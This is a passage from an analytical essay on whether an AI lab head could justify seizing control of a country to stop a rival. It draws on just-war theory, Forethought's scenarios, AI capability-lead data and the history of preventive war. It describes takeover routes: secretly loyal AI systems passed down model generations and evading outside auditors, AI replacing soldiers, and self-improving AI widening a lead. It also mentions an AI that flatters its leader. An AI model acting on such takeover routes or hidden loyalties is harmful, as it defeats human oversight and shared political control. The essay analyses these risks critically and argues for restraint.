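The people a seizure harms may also have done nothing wrong. McMahan, in *The conditions of liability to preventive attack*, distinguishes two justifications for killing in war. People can make themselves liable to attack through their own actions, in which case a necessary and proportionate attack doesn't wrong them. If they are not liable, attacking them can be justified only as the lesser evil, and the harm averted has to be much greater than the harm done. McMahan thinks that planning a murder can make someone liable to defensive force before he acts. Stopping the rival may therefore not wrong him, but a seizure would also take political rights from millions of citizens who planned nothing.

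The laboratory head would have to defend what she did to them as the lesser evil. McMahan points out that a preventive war causes almost certain harm in order to avert speculative harm. Once the speculative harm is discounted for its uncertainty, only a nearly apocalyptic threat could justify such a war. She might reply that permanent tyranny is such a threat, and that a bloodless seizure needs less justification than killing. Both points have some force, but they help her only if she could not have removed the threat without infringing other people's rights.

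Proportionality also limits how long she could rule. The right to self-defence ends when the danger does, so she would have to restore shared control once she had stopped her rival. Yet a defensive seizure, as defined at the start, aims at lasting power. She could promise to give it up, but nobody could make her keep the promise, and she could always point to another rival as a reason to stay in power.

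The laboratory head would also be deciding for herself whether the danger is real, with secret evidence and perhaps the help of an AI that tells her what she wants to hear. McMahan mentions a common objection to preventive war, that accepting it would give aggressors a pretext and make every state more afraid that others would strike first. A rule that let laboratory heads seize control whenever they sincerely felt threatened would have the same effects. If she showed her evidence to an independent judge, the judge could test her fears and would become an ally if the evidence was good.

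### When the milder options fail

The alternatives look weakest when the suspected rival is the government. A regulator won't stop a president who appointed him, and the police may be taking part in the coup. If exposure reduced the chance of a takeover only from 60% to 45%, it would be worth 50, and seizing control would look better at 68. But judges, legislators, regional authorities, army officers and civil servants may resist a president even if the regulator doesn't. A company is also less likely to defeat a government than to defeat another company, so 68 is probably too high.

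She may also have good reasons not to accuse her rival publicly. She may have a source she can't reveal, or evidence that convinces her but wouldn't persuade a court, and an accusation might lead her rival to act sooner. These reasons don't rule out a confidential report to several people with the authority to investigate. If her evidence is too weak to persuade any of them to investigate, she should probably lower her estimate of the danger, unless she thinks all of them are involved.

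Finally, if an emergency left only a day to act, with no time for hearings and audits, a leader could seize control only if she had already prepared to do so. She would have had to make her AI secretly loyal to her months earlier, when she could still have gone to a court or a regulator. An honest leader who hadn't prepared would be left with emergency versions of the milder options, such as warning the other laboratories or shutting down systems that the plotters need.

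All of this could conceivably fail. A president might be using AI to end elections, with solid evidence that he is doing so, courts that no longer function, and a laboratory head who controls the systems he depends on. She would have a strong case for using that control to stop him, for example by refusing to run his systems, disabling them, or helping officials who still obey the law. She would need a further argument to take his place, since none of these steps requires it.

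## Whether the first to move could win and keep control

So far, the laboratory head's chance of success has been an invented number. At 80%, a fairly modest threat was enough to make a bid for control look attractive, and below about 18%, no threat could justify one. Nobody has yet taken over a country with AI, so she has no past attempts to learn from. She has to estimate her chance from arguments about what future AI could do and measurements of how far ahead the best laboratories are today.

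To win, she has to get far enough ahead of her rivals, turn that lead into control of a country, and then keep control against opponents at home and nuclear-armed governments abroad. If each step is 50% likely once the one before it has succeeded, her chance of winning is one in eight. For an 18% chance, each step would have to be about 57% likely.

### Replacing the people a coup needs

Anyone who stages a coup today has to persuade soldiers to take part, which is one reason coups are rare in established democracies. Forethought describes three ways advanced AI could remove this obstacle.

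Davidson pointed out that a head of state could openly demand that military robots obey him. Their designers would also want them to follow the law, and would have to decide what the robots do when his orders conflict with the law, or when courts and ministers disagree about what the law is. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country under threat deploys its robots before anyone has settled these questions, and the robots will sometimes carry out illegal orders.

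Secret loyalty, as in the stories of Reeves and the OpenBrain executive, would suit someone without that authority. Forethought worries that once AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, one generation could pass a secret loyalty on to the next, until some of these systems are working for the army. Forethought concedes that in 2025 it would have been very difficult to build a secret loyalty into a prominent system without anyone noticing, and detection methods will improve. But outside auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are checking, or no access to its training data.

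A small group might be able to seize control without AI in the army if it alone could use the best systems. Forethought estimates that by 2030 one company could run AI equivalent to millions or billions of skilled people, if AI uses computing power as efficiently as the human brain does. The company's leaders could set these systems to work on political strategy, hacking or weapons design. Opponents with similar systems could use them to resist, so exclusive access is dangerous only if the group's systems are far better than its opponents' systems.

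Seizing control with AI requires systems far beyond those of 2025, and loyal AI can only give someone control of a country once its government and army depend on that AI. If someone did take over, Forethought thinks he could stay in power for a very long time. He could replace even his closest allies with AI, strikes would achieve little, and his AI could keep enforcing his wishes indefinitely. But if he ruled only one country, foreign powers could still interfere.

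### How a short lead could grow

Forethought expects fewer companies to compete at the frontier as costs rise, and thinks a government might merge those that remain. Its most important claim about leads is that they could widen once AI does AI research. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that in the first four months after AI takes over all of this research, better software alone will bring as much progress as three years at recent rates. In that case, a laboratory four months ahead of its rivals would have an advantage like that of ChatGPT over GPT-2, a language model about three years older.

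Suppose a rival automates its research four months after the leader and then improves just as fast. The rival is never more than four months behind, but when it starts, the leader has three years' worth of extra progress. If the leader has run out of easy improvements by then, the rival will almost catch up over the next four months, but if the leader is still accelerating, the gap will widen. A leader whose progress was about to slow would have to act within those few months to make its advantage last. Forethought mentions buying up chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors and sabotaging them as possible ways to do this.

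Competition could also increase. According to data that Forethought cites, four groups trained the most expensive models between 2000 and 2020, and more than twenty have done so since. Higher profits may attract newcomers, and thieves may copy a leader's model. Matching an existing model also gets cheaper over time. The cost of developing a frontier model has been growing by a factor of about two and a half each year, while the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has been falling by two-thirds each year. After two years, a new frontier model costs about six times as much, but a follower can match the old one with a ninth of the computing power.

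Forethought considers these reasons weaker overall. Much depends on whether a follower's AI is good enough to defend it against a better one. A bank with last year's AI might still find and fix the flaws in its own software before an attacker found them, but last year's AI might do little against a new kind of weapon.

### What nuclear weapons prevent

If the laboratory head took over a nuclear power, her new government would soon control its weapons, but other countries' weapons would still be an obstacle. Fearon, whose theory of commitment problems explained preventive war, doubts that any lead in AI could overcome them. He makes this argument in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025).

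Fearon argues that nuclear weapons changed war because they let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy compared with the United States or China, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. Even enormous economic growth from AI would not change that. To escape the threat of nuclear attack, a country would need AI that could either destroy all of an enemy's weapons before they were used or stop nearly all of them from arriving.

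A disarming first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles almost simultaneously. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right. If success depended on 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9% reliable, the strike would succeed only about 37% of the time. At 99.99% reliability, it would succeed about 90% of the time, which still leaves a one in ten chance of losing cities. The attacker could not rehearse the whole attack and would not know which figure was right. AI could simulate it, but the simulations would rest on assumptions that nobody could check against a real attack.

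Fearon expects any damage that hacking does to an enemy's communications to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the enemy's nuclear weapons or overthrow its government. The enemy could also disconnect its nuclear systems from outside networks more thoroughly than it does now.

He thinks missile defence is even harder. The other side can add decoys, build missiles that change course unpredictably, or use weapons that aren't missiles. Russian fears of American missile defences seem to have contributed to the development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range. Countries can take such countermeasures without advanced AI. Some limits would hold however clever the attacker's AI was. If a general chooses a route by tossing a coin in private, for example, no AI can predict the choice.

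Fearon allows one exception, which is AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders. He does not know what anyone could do about that, but he considers the idea fanciful. He also points out that if AI did bring godlike powers, racing to get them first would make little sense, because no safeguards would be secure enough for people to trust even their own government with them. The laboratory head would have to explain why people should trust her with such powers when they could not trust their government.

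Fearon makes a strong case that conquering a nuclear power is unlikely to work, but it doesn't cover the many countries without nuclear weapons. It also depends on the defender having enough time, since even a well-prepared country may not be able to adapt within four months. Fearon's partial answer is that the attacker needs time too, because a brilliant design for a weapon is useless until people have built the factories, settled thousands of small decisions and trained an army to use it. A cautious attacker might hold back anyway, because she couldn't know that her plan would work.

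The same argument is little help in judging whether someone could take over her own country, because a president can't use nuclear missiles against conspirators in the next building. The laboratory head could therefore have a fair chance of seizing her own country and almost none of dominating the rest. Then she might stop a domestic rival but not a foreign one.

### A company against a state

A company trying to overpower a government from outside would find Fearon's problem of turning ideas into equipment harder than a state would. It has no army and few suitable factories. Its datacentres are large buildings at known addresses, and they need electricity, cooling and replacement parts. Until robots can do the maintenance, the company also needs technicians and suppliers, who can refuse to work with it.

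Governments also depend on people, who sometimes refuse orders. Forethought gives the example of the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, when President Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy left office rather than obey. A third official carried out the order, but the public outcry contributed to Nixon's resignation the following year. A president with AI officials might have faced no resignations and little delay.

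Forethought's scenarios mostly avoid a contest between a company and a state, because the government itself buys the company's AI, puts it in charge of weapons and communications, and learns too late that it obeys someone else. If so, the physical limits on a company matter only while the state keeps enough people, or enough independent suppliers, in important positions. Forethought also mentions a slower route, in which a company with a monopoly outgrows the rest of the economy until it owns most of the country, perhaps without breaking any law. Forethought doesn't say how likely this is, and legislators would have years to respond.

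Because of these limits, the laboratory head has very little chance of success today, however well her systems score on tests. Even a president still needs people to carry out his orders, and a fast-improving AI doesn't help him much until it can take over their work.

### How long leads have lasted

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, The Decoder's report on Epoch's July 2026 analysis, the lead had changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median model led for about seven weeks.

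A laboratory can stay ahead for much longer than seven weeks, because these figures are for individual models and a company's new model often replaces its own earlier one. Epoch AI lists 13 models that set a record between September 2024 and June 2026, ten of them from OpenAI. Google took the lead twice, for 16 and 23 days. OpenAI otherwise led for six to seven months at a time, until Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed it in June 2026.

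But the margins are small. The top score has risen steadily by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a seven-week lead equals about two points, and recent top scores are uncertain by about three points either way. Claude Fable 5 was ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by less than one point, and in another version of Epoch AI's table, GPT-5.5 Pro is slightly ahead. A laboratory head who relied on such scores might not know whether she was leading.

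Other comparisons also show a close contest. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a ranking based on people's votes between pairs of answers. In March 2026, 22 points separated first place from fourth among Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI. With that gap, voters would choose the first-place model's answer over the fourth-place model's about 53% of the time.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a little further behind. Since January 2026, the best of them have trailed the best closed models by about four months, according to Epoch AI. The average gap was 8 points, which is closer to seven months of progress at the frontier's usual pace, so the size of the lag depends on the measure. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14 months.

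Judging by test scores, no laboratory has yet had anything like the lead a takeover would require, but the scores can mislead. Epoch AI warns that developers can tune their models to do well on particular tests, which makes them look more capable than they are. The scores also mostly cover models the public can use. Forethought gives the example of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic developed between January and March 2024 but didn't release until June. That three-month delay is almost as long as the whole time o1 held the lead. Rivals have unreleased models too, so the delays partly cancel out, but a laboratory that stopped releasing its best systems could build a lead that no public ranking would show.

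### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

The record of past leads in AI comes from a period when people directed most of the research. If automating research produces a sudden jump, the first signs should appear inside the laboratories. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public tests can't show how much AI is accelerating its own development, and that measuring it requires direct evidence from companies. Those companies have the most to gain from the evidence, and outsiders can rarely check it.

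Anthropic says that Claude writes most of the company's code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people now struggle to review all of it. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that don't speed up limit how much faster the whole can go. If coding takes half the time in a research project and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, the project would go only twice as fast.

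In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development, based on ratings by its own models, but it found no sustained doubling in its overall pace of research. Amdahl's law makes this unsurprising, because the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole can go.

Some outside evidence comes from Epoch AI, which looked at the code behind Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Contributors completed very demanding pieces of work on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8% a year later. This suggests that AI is helping programmers do more, although coding is only one part of research.

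IFP, an American think tank, reviewed the evidence up to August 2026. In one experiment on an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement in five to seven days, compared with 23% for two human researchers given similar time. IFP also cites a simple forecast by METR, which tests AI systems, that AI will do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. But evidence of an overall acceleration is mixed. Anthropic's measurements suggest that its Mythos models began a steeper trend, while independent measurements by Epoch showed no recent speed-up.

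Even a steeper trend might have a cause other than AI speeding up its own development. Progress on Epoch's index nearly doubled in speed in April 2024, well before AI could do much research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that this roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error. Competitors can pick up a new technique within months, but they would find it much harder to catch a laboratory whose AI keeps producing new ones.

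A steady trend in 2026 is also weak evidence about what will happen when automation is nearly complete. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research could go at most ten times as fast. At 99%, the limit would be a hundred times. Most of the acceleration could therefore come when the last few tasks are automated.

Other limits might take over, such as the computing power available for experiments. IFP also says full automation might only keep progress at its present rate, or AI might improve quickly at problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, but less at messier work. Taking over a country is messier work, so an AI that improved in this way might not become much better at it. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely. The company believes it is on a path where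 efficiency keeps rising while people decide the direction, and it considers full self-improvement a further possibility.

### What would change the estimate

In Davidson's scenario, a laboratory would make as much progress in four months as it had in the previous three years. At 14 points a year, that would be about 42 points on Epoch's index, compared with fewer than five in a normal four months. Even half that gain would be strong evidence that AI had begun to speed up its own development, provided the laboratory let outsiders test the model. A lead that grew with each generation of models would also raise the estimate, especially if rivals with plenty of chips and talent kept falling further behind.

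The case for a lasting advantage would be much weaker if a laboratory automated nearly all of its research and competitors still caught up within a few months, or if thousands of AI researchers added little because they were all waiting for the same computers.

Changes within government could matter more than any of these. A laboratory head has a better chance of taking a country if its army replaces soldiers with AI from a single supplier, even if her lead over other laboratories stays the same. Her chance falls if auditors show in realistic trials that they can find secret loyalties in the AI, or if officers can still switch off the machines. The best evidence about control beyond one country would be a change in nuclear forces. Fearon's argument would be much weaker if a government could reliably track all of an enemy's submarines and the enemy found no way to hide them again.

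### Acting on an advantage that isn't there

A mistaken belief in the first mover's advantage can do more harm than a real advantage. Suppose the laboratory head thinks her rival is 40% likely to take control and her own bid has an 80% chance of success. With the usual numbers, waiting is worth 60 and acting seems to be worth 68. If her real chance is 20%, acting is worth only 2. She would give up a good chance of keeping shared control because she misjudged her own system, perhaps after it spent a few months at the top of a ranking.

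Governments could make the same mistake about each other. In a chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues, as Patell and Guest do, that leaders may attack because they believe in a first-mover advantage, whether or not it exists. Fearon doubts that confidence in a first strike would lead to a planned attack outside a crisis. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike.

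Experts disagree about how to shorten this dangerous period. In the same collection, Sarah Kreps thinks that most of the danger comes from a long period of uncertainty before AGI, when each side has to guess what the other can do, so faster and more open progress might be safer. Miles Brundage replies that speed makes companies and countries cut corners. More openness would help on either view, but competition gives companies reasons to exaggerate their progress as well as to hide it. A chief executive might tell investors that her company's lead is about to become permanent only to raise money, but a rival who believes her has a reason to act before then.

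## What history and experiments show about striking first from fear

Political scientists have looked for leaders who struck first out of fear, mostly in wars between states. They have found very few who attacked because they thought they were about to be attacked, and many more who may have attacked because they expected to be weaker later. If fear works as the argument for a defensive seizure assumes, history should contain many frightened leaders who struck first.

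### Three preemptive wars

In 1995 the political scientist Dan Reiter published a count of preemptive wars, meaning wars started for fear of an imminent attack. The count excludes conquests and attacks made for fear of a war years away. According to RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, he found only three since 1815: the First World War, China's attack on United Nations forces in Korea, and Israel's war with its Arab neighbours in 1967.

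Reiter thinks such wars are rare because leaders know that fear can drag both sides into a war neither wants, so they turn to diplomacy in a crisis. This fits Schelling's result that two clear-headed rivals need not frighten each other into fighting. Leaders also have political reasons to hold back, because a state that strikes first looks like the aggressor and may lose allies or unite its enemies. In October 1973 Israel decided not to strike Egypt first, though it had done so in 1967. RAND cites the 1973 decision as a case where the political harm of striking first outweighed even a considerable military advantage.

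With so few cases, a dispute about any one of them matters. Scott Sagan, another political scientist, has argued that the great powers went to war in 1914 more to keep their promises to allies than to strike first. Kurtulus (2007), in *The Notion of a “Pre-emptive War”*, disputes the 1967 case. He thinks a preemptive war requires an acute crisis with forces on high alert, offensive weapons that are vulnerable to attack, and rough equality in offensive strength, and that the Six Day War did not meet all of these conditions. If both critics are right, China's entry into the Korean War is the only case left. But Kurtulus's conditions are stricter than the laboratory head's argument requires, because a leader can strike out of fear without being evenly matched with the enemy.

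Stephen Van Evera objects that there have been more than three preemptive wars. He also thinks even a few are worth worrying about, because they were so destructive and could happen again.

A count of wars leaves out the occasions when leaders came close. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy's advisers discussed attacking the Soviet missile sites for some time before they asked the military how well an attack would work, and the answer was sobering. The crisis ended without a war, so it isn't in the count. The count also doesn't show how often leaders had a reason to preempt. If there have been 300 crises since 1815 in which each side feared a first strike, three wars would mean that leaders almost always hold back, but if there have been only ten, leaders struck first nearly a third of the time.

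The events of 1914 show how a false belief about the advantage of striking first can do damage. German planners thought they could defeat France or Russia alone but would struggle against both together, so they had to mobilise faster than Russia and defeat France first. Armies across Europe believed that attacking was easier than defending. They had ignored the lessons of the American Civil War and the Boer War, and misjudged what barbed wire and machine guns would do to an advancing army. The German plan also required invading Belgium, the step most likely to bring Britain into the war. German politicians were desperately trying to keep Britain out and did not know that their army's plan would bring it in.

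### Fear of being weaker later

German leaders in 1914 also expected Russia to outgrow them, so their fear was partly preventive. Preventive motives are much easier to find than preemptive ones. According to an essay from the Carnegie Council, an institute for ethics in international affairs, preventive wars are common if judged by the reasons attackers give, since most countries that attack without an immediate provocation believe they are preventing something worse. That standard is loose, because an aggressor has good reason to describe a conquest as prevention.

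In *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, Lindley (2006) tried to identify such wars without relying on attackers' excuses. He used existing databases of the 79 major wars between states from 1816 to 1997, which label some states "revisionist" because they wanted to change the status quo. He counted a war as preemptive or preventive if a state that was content with the status quo attacked a revisionist one. His best estimate is that 29% of the wars qualify, with a range of 19% to 33% depending on the coding rules. The share was 15% to 18% from 1815 to 1900 and 30% to 39% after 1945.

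The databases do not record how soon the attacker expected trouble, so Lindley could not separate preemption from prevention. But 29% of 79 wars is about 23, and if Reiter is right that only three were preemptive, around twenty would be preventive. This estimate is rough because contented states can attack for reasons other than fear, perhaps to punish an insult, and revisionist states can attack out of fear.

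The states that struck first for defensive reasons had less than half the power of the states they attacked, while revisionist attackers were usually at least twice as strong as their victims. An earlier section suggested that a company should hesitate to move against a government that will win either way. Lindley's figures are a reason not to rely on that hesitation, although they cover only the weak states that attacked, and many others may have decided against it because of the odds. Attackers in general have also become worse at judging those odds. They won 73% of the wars they started in the nineteenth century but only 33% of those they started after 1945.

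Still, leaders often pass up good opportunities for preventive war. Richard Ned Lebow found that if states attacked whenever their window of opportunity was closing, Germany would have attacked Russia well before 1914, but domestic pressures and worries about its reputation held it back. Randall Schweller argued that democracies rarely start preventive wars. RAND considers that claim increasingly doubtful, given later research and the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

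### The race against a German bomb

*Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper on American attitudes to striking first, describes the Manhattan Project during the Second World War as a preemptive race against supposed parallel efforts in Nazi Germany. Fear of a German bomb was reasonable at first. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, Germany had some of the world's best physicists, and nobody in London or Washington could tell what they were doing.

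The Allies raced Germany to the bomb and also attacked its programme. Fuhrmann recounts in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that British commandos tried and failed in 1942 to destroy a plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water, a material the Allies thought essential to a German bomb. In November 1943 Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on the plant, which set back production by a few months. When the Germans tried to move the heavy water and equipment out of Norway by ferry in 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry in a lake. Researchers at Georgia Tech also trace the targeting of nuclear scientists to this period, when Allied and Soviet forces raced to capture those who had worked for Germany. In their data, at least four countries have since captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists from nine national programmes.

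Germany turned out to be far behind. The Americans had a working reactor in December 1942, and Germany still had none when it surrendered in May 1945.

The Allies may still have been right to race, because a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been so terrible that even a small chance of it could justify an enormous effort. But the same reasoning makes such a fear hard to correct. If the rival is awful enough, the formula for the strike threshold gives a very low value, and almost any evidence is enough to meet it. The Allies had a strong reason to act and little reason to wait for better information. A mistake of this kind does fairly little harm if it only wastes a research programme, but it would do far more if it ended shared control.

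The project also continued after the fear that started it had ended. The United States dropped its two bombs on Japan three months after Germany surrendered. Rotblat had left by then, but most of the other scientists who had joined for fear of Hitler had stayed.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, spent the war trying to make sure Hitler didn't get the bomb first, and within weeks of its end he was open to using force to keep Stalin from getting one. In September 1945 he told *The New York Times* that if Moscow would not accept international control of atomic weapons, the United States should consider attacking Soviet research facilities to keep its monopoly. The following January he wrote to Congress that there must either be an enforceable agreement to outlaw the weapons or "exclusive supremacy" for the United States and its allies.

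### Why America did not attack the Soviet Union

The debate over a preventive war lasted ten years. It is probably the most useful case for judging the laboratory head's argument, because for the first four years only one country had a weapon that seemed able to decide any war, and its leaders knew the monopoly would not last.

Many people who wanted to use the American atomic monopoly were in the air force, which stood to gain a larger share of the budget from a strategy built on bombing. In 1946 its commander, Henry Arnold, said the only defence against an atomic bomb was to "hit it before it starts". In June 1948 the Air War College concluded that attacking before the Soviets had weapons of mass destruction appeared to be the only way to make the country secure in the long run. Civilians made similar arguments. Winston Churchill was among the most hawkish, and the philosopher Bertrand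 Russell wanted to use the monopoly to force Moscow to accept international control.

According to *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur* (Field, 2014), John von Neumann, a mathematician and a founder of game theory, saw the rivalry as a prisoner's dilemma between two rational, selfish players. Each would do better by attacking, whatever the other did, as long as an attack had some chance of destroying the enemy's weapons or its will to retaliate. On this view, the only defensible policy was to attack immediately.

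Field notes that, oddly, the advice to strike first doesn't depend on who is stronger. Under it, a stronger country should strike to destroy the enemy's forces while it can, and a weaker one should strike because surprise is its best hope and it may otherwise lose its weapons before it can use them. Since the conclusion is the same in both cases, better intelligence can't improve the argument, and people who find it convincing are unlikely to change their minds when the balance shifts. The laboratory head should be suspicious of her reasoning if she would have wanted to seize control whether she was ahead or behind.

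Opponents of preventive war made both moral and practical arguments. Henry Stimson, a former secretary of war, called it "worse than nonsense" and said it showed no understanding of what the world's peoples would tolerate. He thought Americans would be terribly miscast as conquerors. John Foster Dulles, later Eisenhower's secretary of state, warned that starting such a war would put America's own free institutions in the greatest danger. Critics of a race for superintelligence now make a similar argument.

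President Truman never accepted the case for preventive war. RAND found no sign that calls for it increased straight after the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949, and in April 1950 Truman approved a policy that emphatically rejected it. The pressure came back two months later with the Korean War. In August the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, told a crowd in Boston that America should attack and become the first "aggressor for peace". Truman reprimanded him. When the head of the air force's university told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites within a week if ordered to, the air force removed him from his post. A former air force secretary sent Truman a plan that included bombing the Soviet Union if it joined the war, and Truman dismissed the plan as "bunk". But Truman's diary shows that he thought about ending the war with a nuclear ultimatum to Stalin.

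Eisenhower took the question more seriously. By the summer of 1953 the United States had about 1,000 atomic bombs. The Soviet Union had perhaps 50 in 1952, and only short-range bombers to carry them, but in August 1953 it tested a much more powerful bomb. Eisenhower's worry about the endless cost of deterrence led him to ask whether America had a duty to future generations to start a war at the best moment it could choose. In May 1954 a group of military planners told him the country should consider "deliberately precipitating war" before the Soviets became a real threat to American territory. He raised the question himself at several National Security Council meetings and said he was not being facetious. In January 1955 he signed a policy that ruled out preventive war and any act meant to provoke war.

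Both presidents rejected a war based on a forecast of Soviet power, but neither ruled out striking first if a Soviet attack seemed imminent.

Studies of the episode disagree about how close it came to war. RAND thinks the advocates of preventive war were never more than a small minority, whereas Field says support was remarkably widespread and included far more than a lunatic fringe. Both may be right, since a minority made up of generals, senators and cabinet members has more influence than most groups its size.

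They also differ about why it didn't happen. *Historical Trends on Preemption* gives a strong moral aversion to starting wars as the most important reason. Field thinks the restraint shows that people are not the rational, selfish players of von Neumann's theory. But a selfish leader could also have held back if he thought that even a successful war would leave his country worse off than peace. In that case the rivalry was a trust game, and von Neumann had misjudged the payoffs. There were also practical reasons not to attack. Soviet troops could have marched into Western Europe in response, and the British gave no support when American officials asked them in July 1950 about attacking the Soviet Union if China joined the Korean War. It is therefore hard to know whether moral aversion alone would have prevented an attack.

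The United States did not strike first, and the Soviet Union built thousands of nuclear weapons but never used them against the United States. Many well-informed people had been persuaded by the forecast that a hostile dictatorship would strike once it was strong enough. This one good outcome shows that such an attack was not certain, but it doesn't prove that the risk was small.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

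Governments have been more willing to bomb a rival's nuclear facilities than to start a full-scale preventive war. Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen such attacks since 1941 on countries that did not yet have nuclear weapons. Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and the United States hit Iraqi sites in 1991, 1993 and 1998.

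He also lists many attacks that leaders planned or discussed and then dropped, which a count of actual attacks would miss. President Kennedy considered destroying China's programme, and the options included tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs. Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant, which her government called off at the last minute. The Soviet Union asked for American help to attack a South African plant in the 1970s, and Washington did not respond favourably.

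*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009) uses a data set of cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a country attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it, and tests which conditions made this more likely. States were more likely to act when they thought the other country might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. A history of violent conflict between the two countries was a strong predictor, with an estimated effect of 2.845 and a standard error of 1.006. Another team obtained the same numbers from the original data and code, according to an entry under the paper's title in FORRT's database of attempts to repeat published research. This confirms the calculation, but not the judgement about which cases count as serious consideration.

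Most of the attacks took place during wars that had already begun. Good Authority, a website where political scientists write for a general audience, counted only two in peacetime, Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria. The count predates June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran. Israel and Iran had already fired missiles at each other in 2024, so those attacks fit the pattern that countries fear a programme most when they have already fought its owner. This pattern is mildly reassuring about AI laboratories, which have sued one another but have no history of violence, and less reassuring about governments.

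The kind of rival matters too. Every country without nuclear weapons that suffered such an attack was undemocratic, even though Australia, Britain, France and India, all democracies, considered or built a bomb. Fuhrmann thinks dictatorships seem more threatening because their institutions are opaque and little restrains their leaders. A secretive company whose founder controls its board could seem threatening for the same reasons.

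Fuhrmann and Kreps did not find that fear of retaliation or of international condemnation deterred attackers. This seems to conflict with what leaders said. Indian officials worried that the world would condemn them, American officials thought the consequences of attacking China and North Korea would be too severe, and George W. Bush refused to bomb the Syrian reactor partly because of the reaction he expected. How the data were defined may explain some of the difference. If the data group leaders who planned an attack but decided against it with those who attacked, the analysis could miss the fears that stop leaders at the last moment.

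Levy adds in his book chapter *Preventive War* that even a limited shift in power can trigger a preventive response if it crosses an important military threshold, and that the clearest example is acquiring nuclear weapons. Artificial general intelligence could look like another such threshold, although a government would find it much harder to tell when a rival was about to cross it.

The 1981 raid is also evidence on whether such attacks work. It destroyed the reactor and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, a small toll if it kept Saddam Hussein from getting the bomb. But according to an analysis from Harvard's Belfer Center, Iraq intended the reactor to provide know-how for a later one, not to produce plutonium for weapons. The attack set off a much more focused and determined effort, and by the time the Gulf War interrupted it in 1991, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear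 capability. If this is right, Israel helped create the programme it feared, much as the laboratory head's precautions could persuade her rival to prepare a seizure of his own.

### Rulers who remove their partners

Unlike a state at war, which attacks foreigners, the laboratory head would be turning on people in her own country, and perhaps in her own company. Her position is closer to that of a dictator who shares power with former comrades. Each of them commands soldiers and could use them to take everything, and no court can hold any of them to a promise. A dictator who throws his partners out is ending shared control because he fears that they will end it first, so this kind of purge is close to a defensive seizure.

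Roessler (2011), in *The Enemy Within*, asked why African rulers exclude whole ethnic groups from government when this often leads to civil war. He answered that the commitment problem leads a ruler to remove his rivals before they can remove him. To test this, he combined an existing data set on which ethnic groups hold power with his own records of who took part in coups and rebellions in sub-Saharan Africa.

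Rulers were significantly more likely to exclude the allies who had helped them come to power than to exclude other groups in the government. In the first three years after their exclusion, these allies and their ethnic groups were sixteen times as likely to rebel as when they were represented at the top. Exclusion reduced the risk of a coup but increased the risk of a civil war.

The purges did not cause all of that increase. A minister who wants to overthrow the president can use the soldiers under his command, but once he loses his post, his main remaining option is a rebellion in the provinces. Rulers also tend to purge the partners they fear most, and some of those would have been dangerous anyway. How much danger a sixteenfold increase implies depends on the starting risk. A 0.5% chance of rebellion would become 8%, which is serious but far from certain.

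It can be rational for a ruler to trade a risk of a coup for a risk of civil war, even when the trade leaves the country worse off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sharing power gives him a 30% chance of falling to a coup, and that a purge cuts this to 5% but brings a 40% chance of civil war. If a coup would do him 100 units of harm and a civil war in a distant province 30, his expected harm is 30 if he shares power and 17 if he carries out the purge. If a coup would do the country 20 units of harm and a civil war 100, the country's expected harm is 6 if he shares power and 41 if he carries out the purge.

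Roessler (2016) calls this dilemma the coup–civil war trap. In a review of the book, Hendrix describes the two risks as competing. Bringing other groups into government may lower the risk of civil war but raise the risk of a coup. Whether rulers still share power depends partly on how well each side could fight. According to another review, *Philip Roessler. Ethnic Politics and State Power in Africa*, the analysis suggests more power-sharing, fewer rebellions and a higher risk of coups when both the government and its challengers are strong. Excluding a partner who could raise an effective rebellion is risky, which is part of why a ruler shares power. If AI let him put down a rebellion easily, he would lose an important reason to keep his partners.

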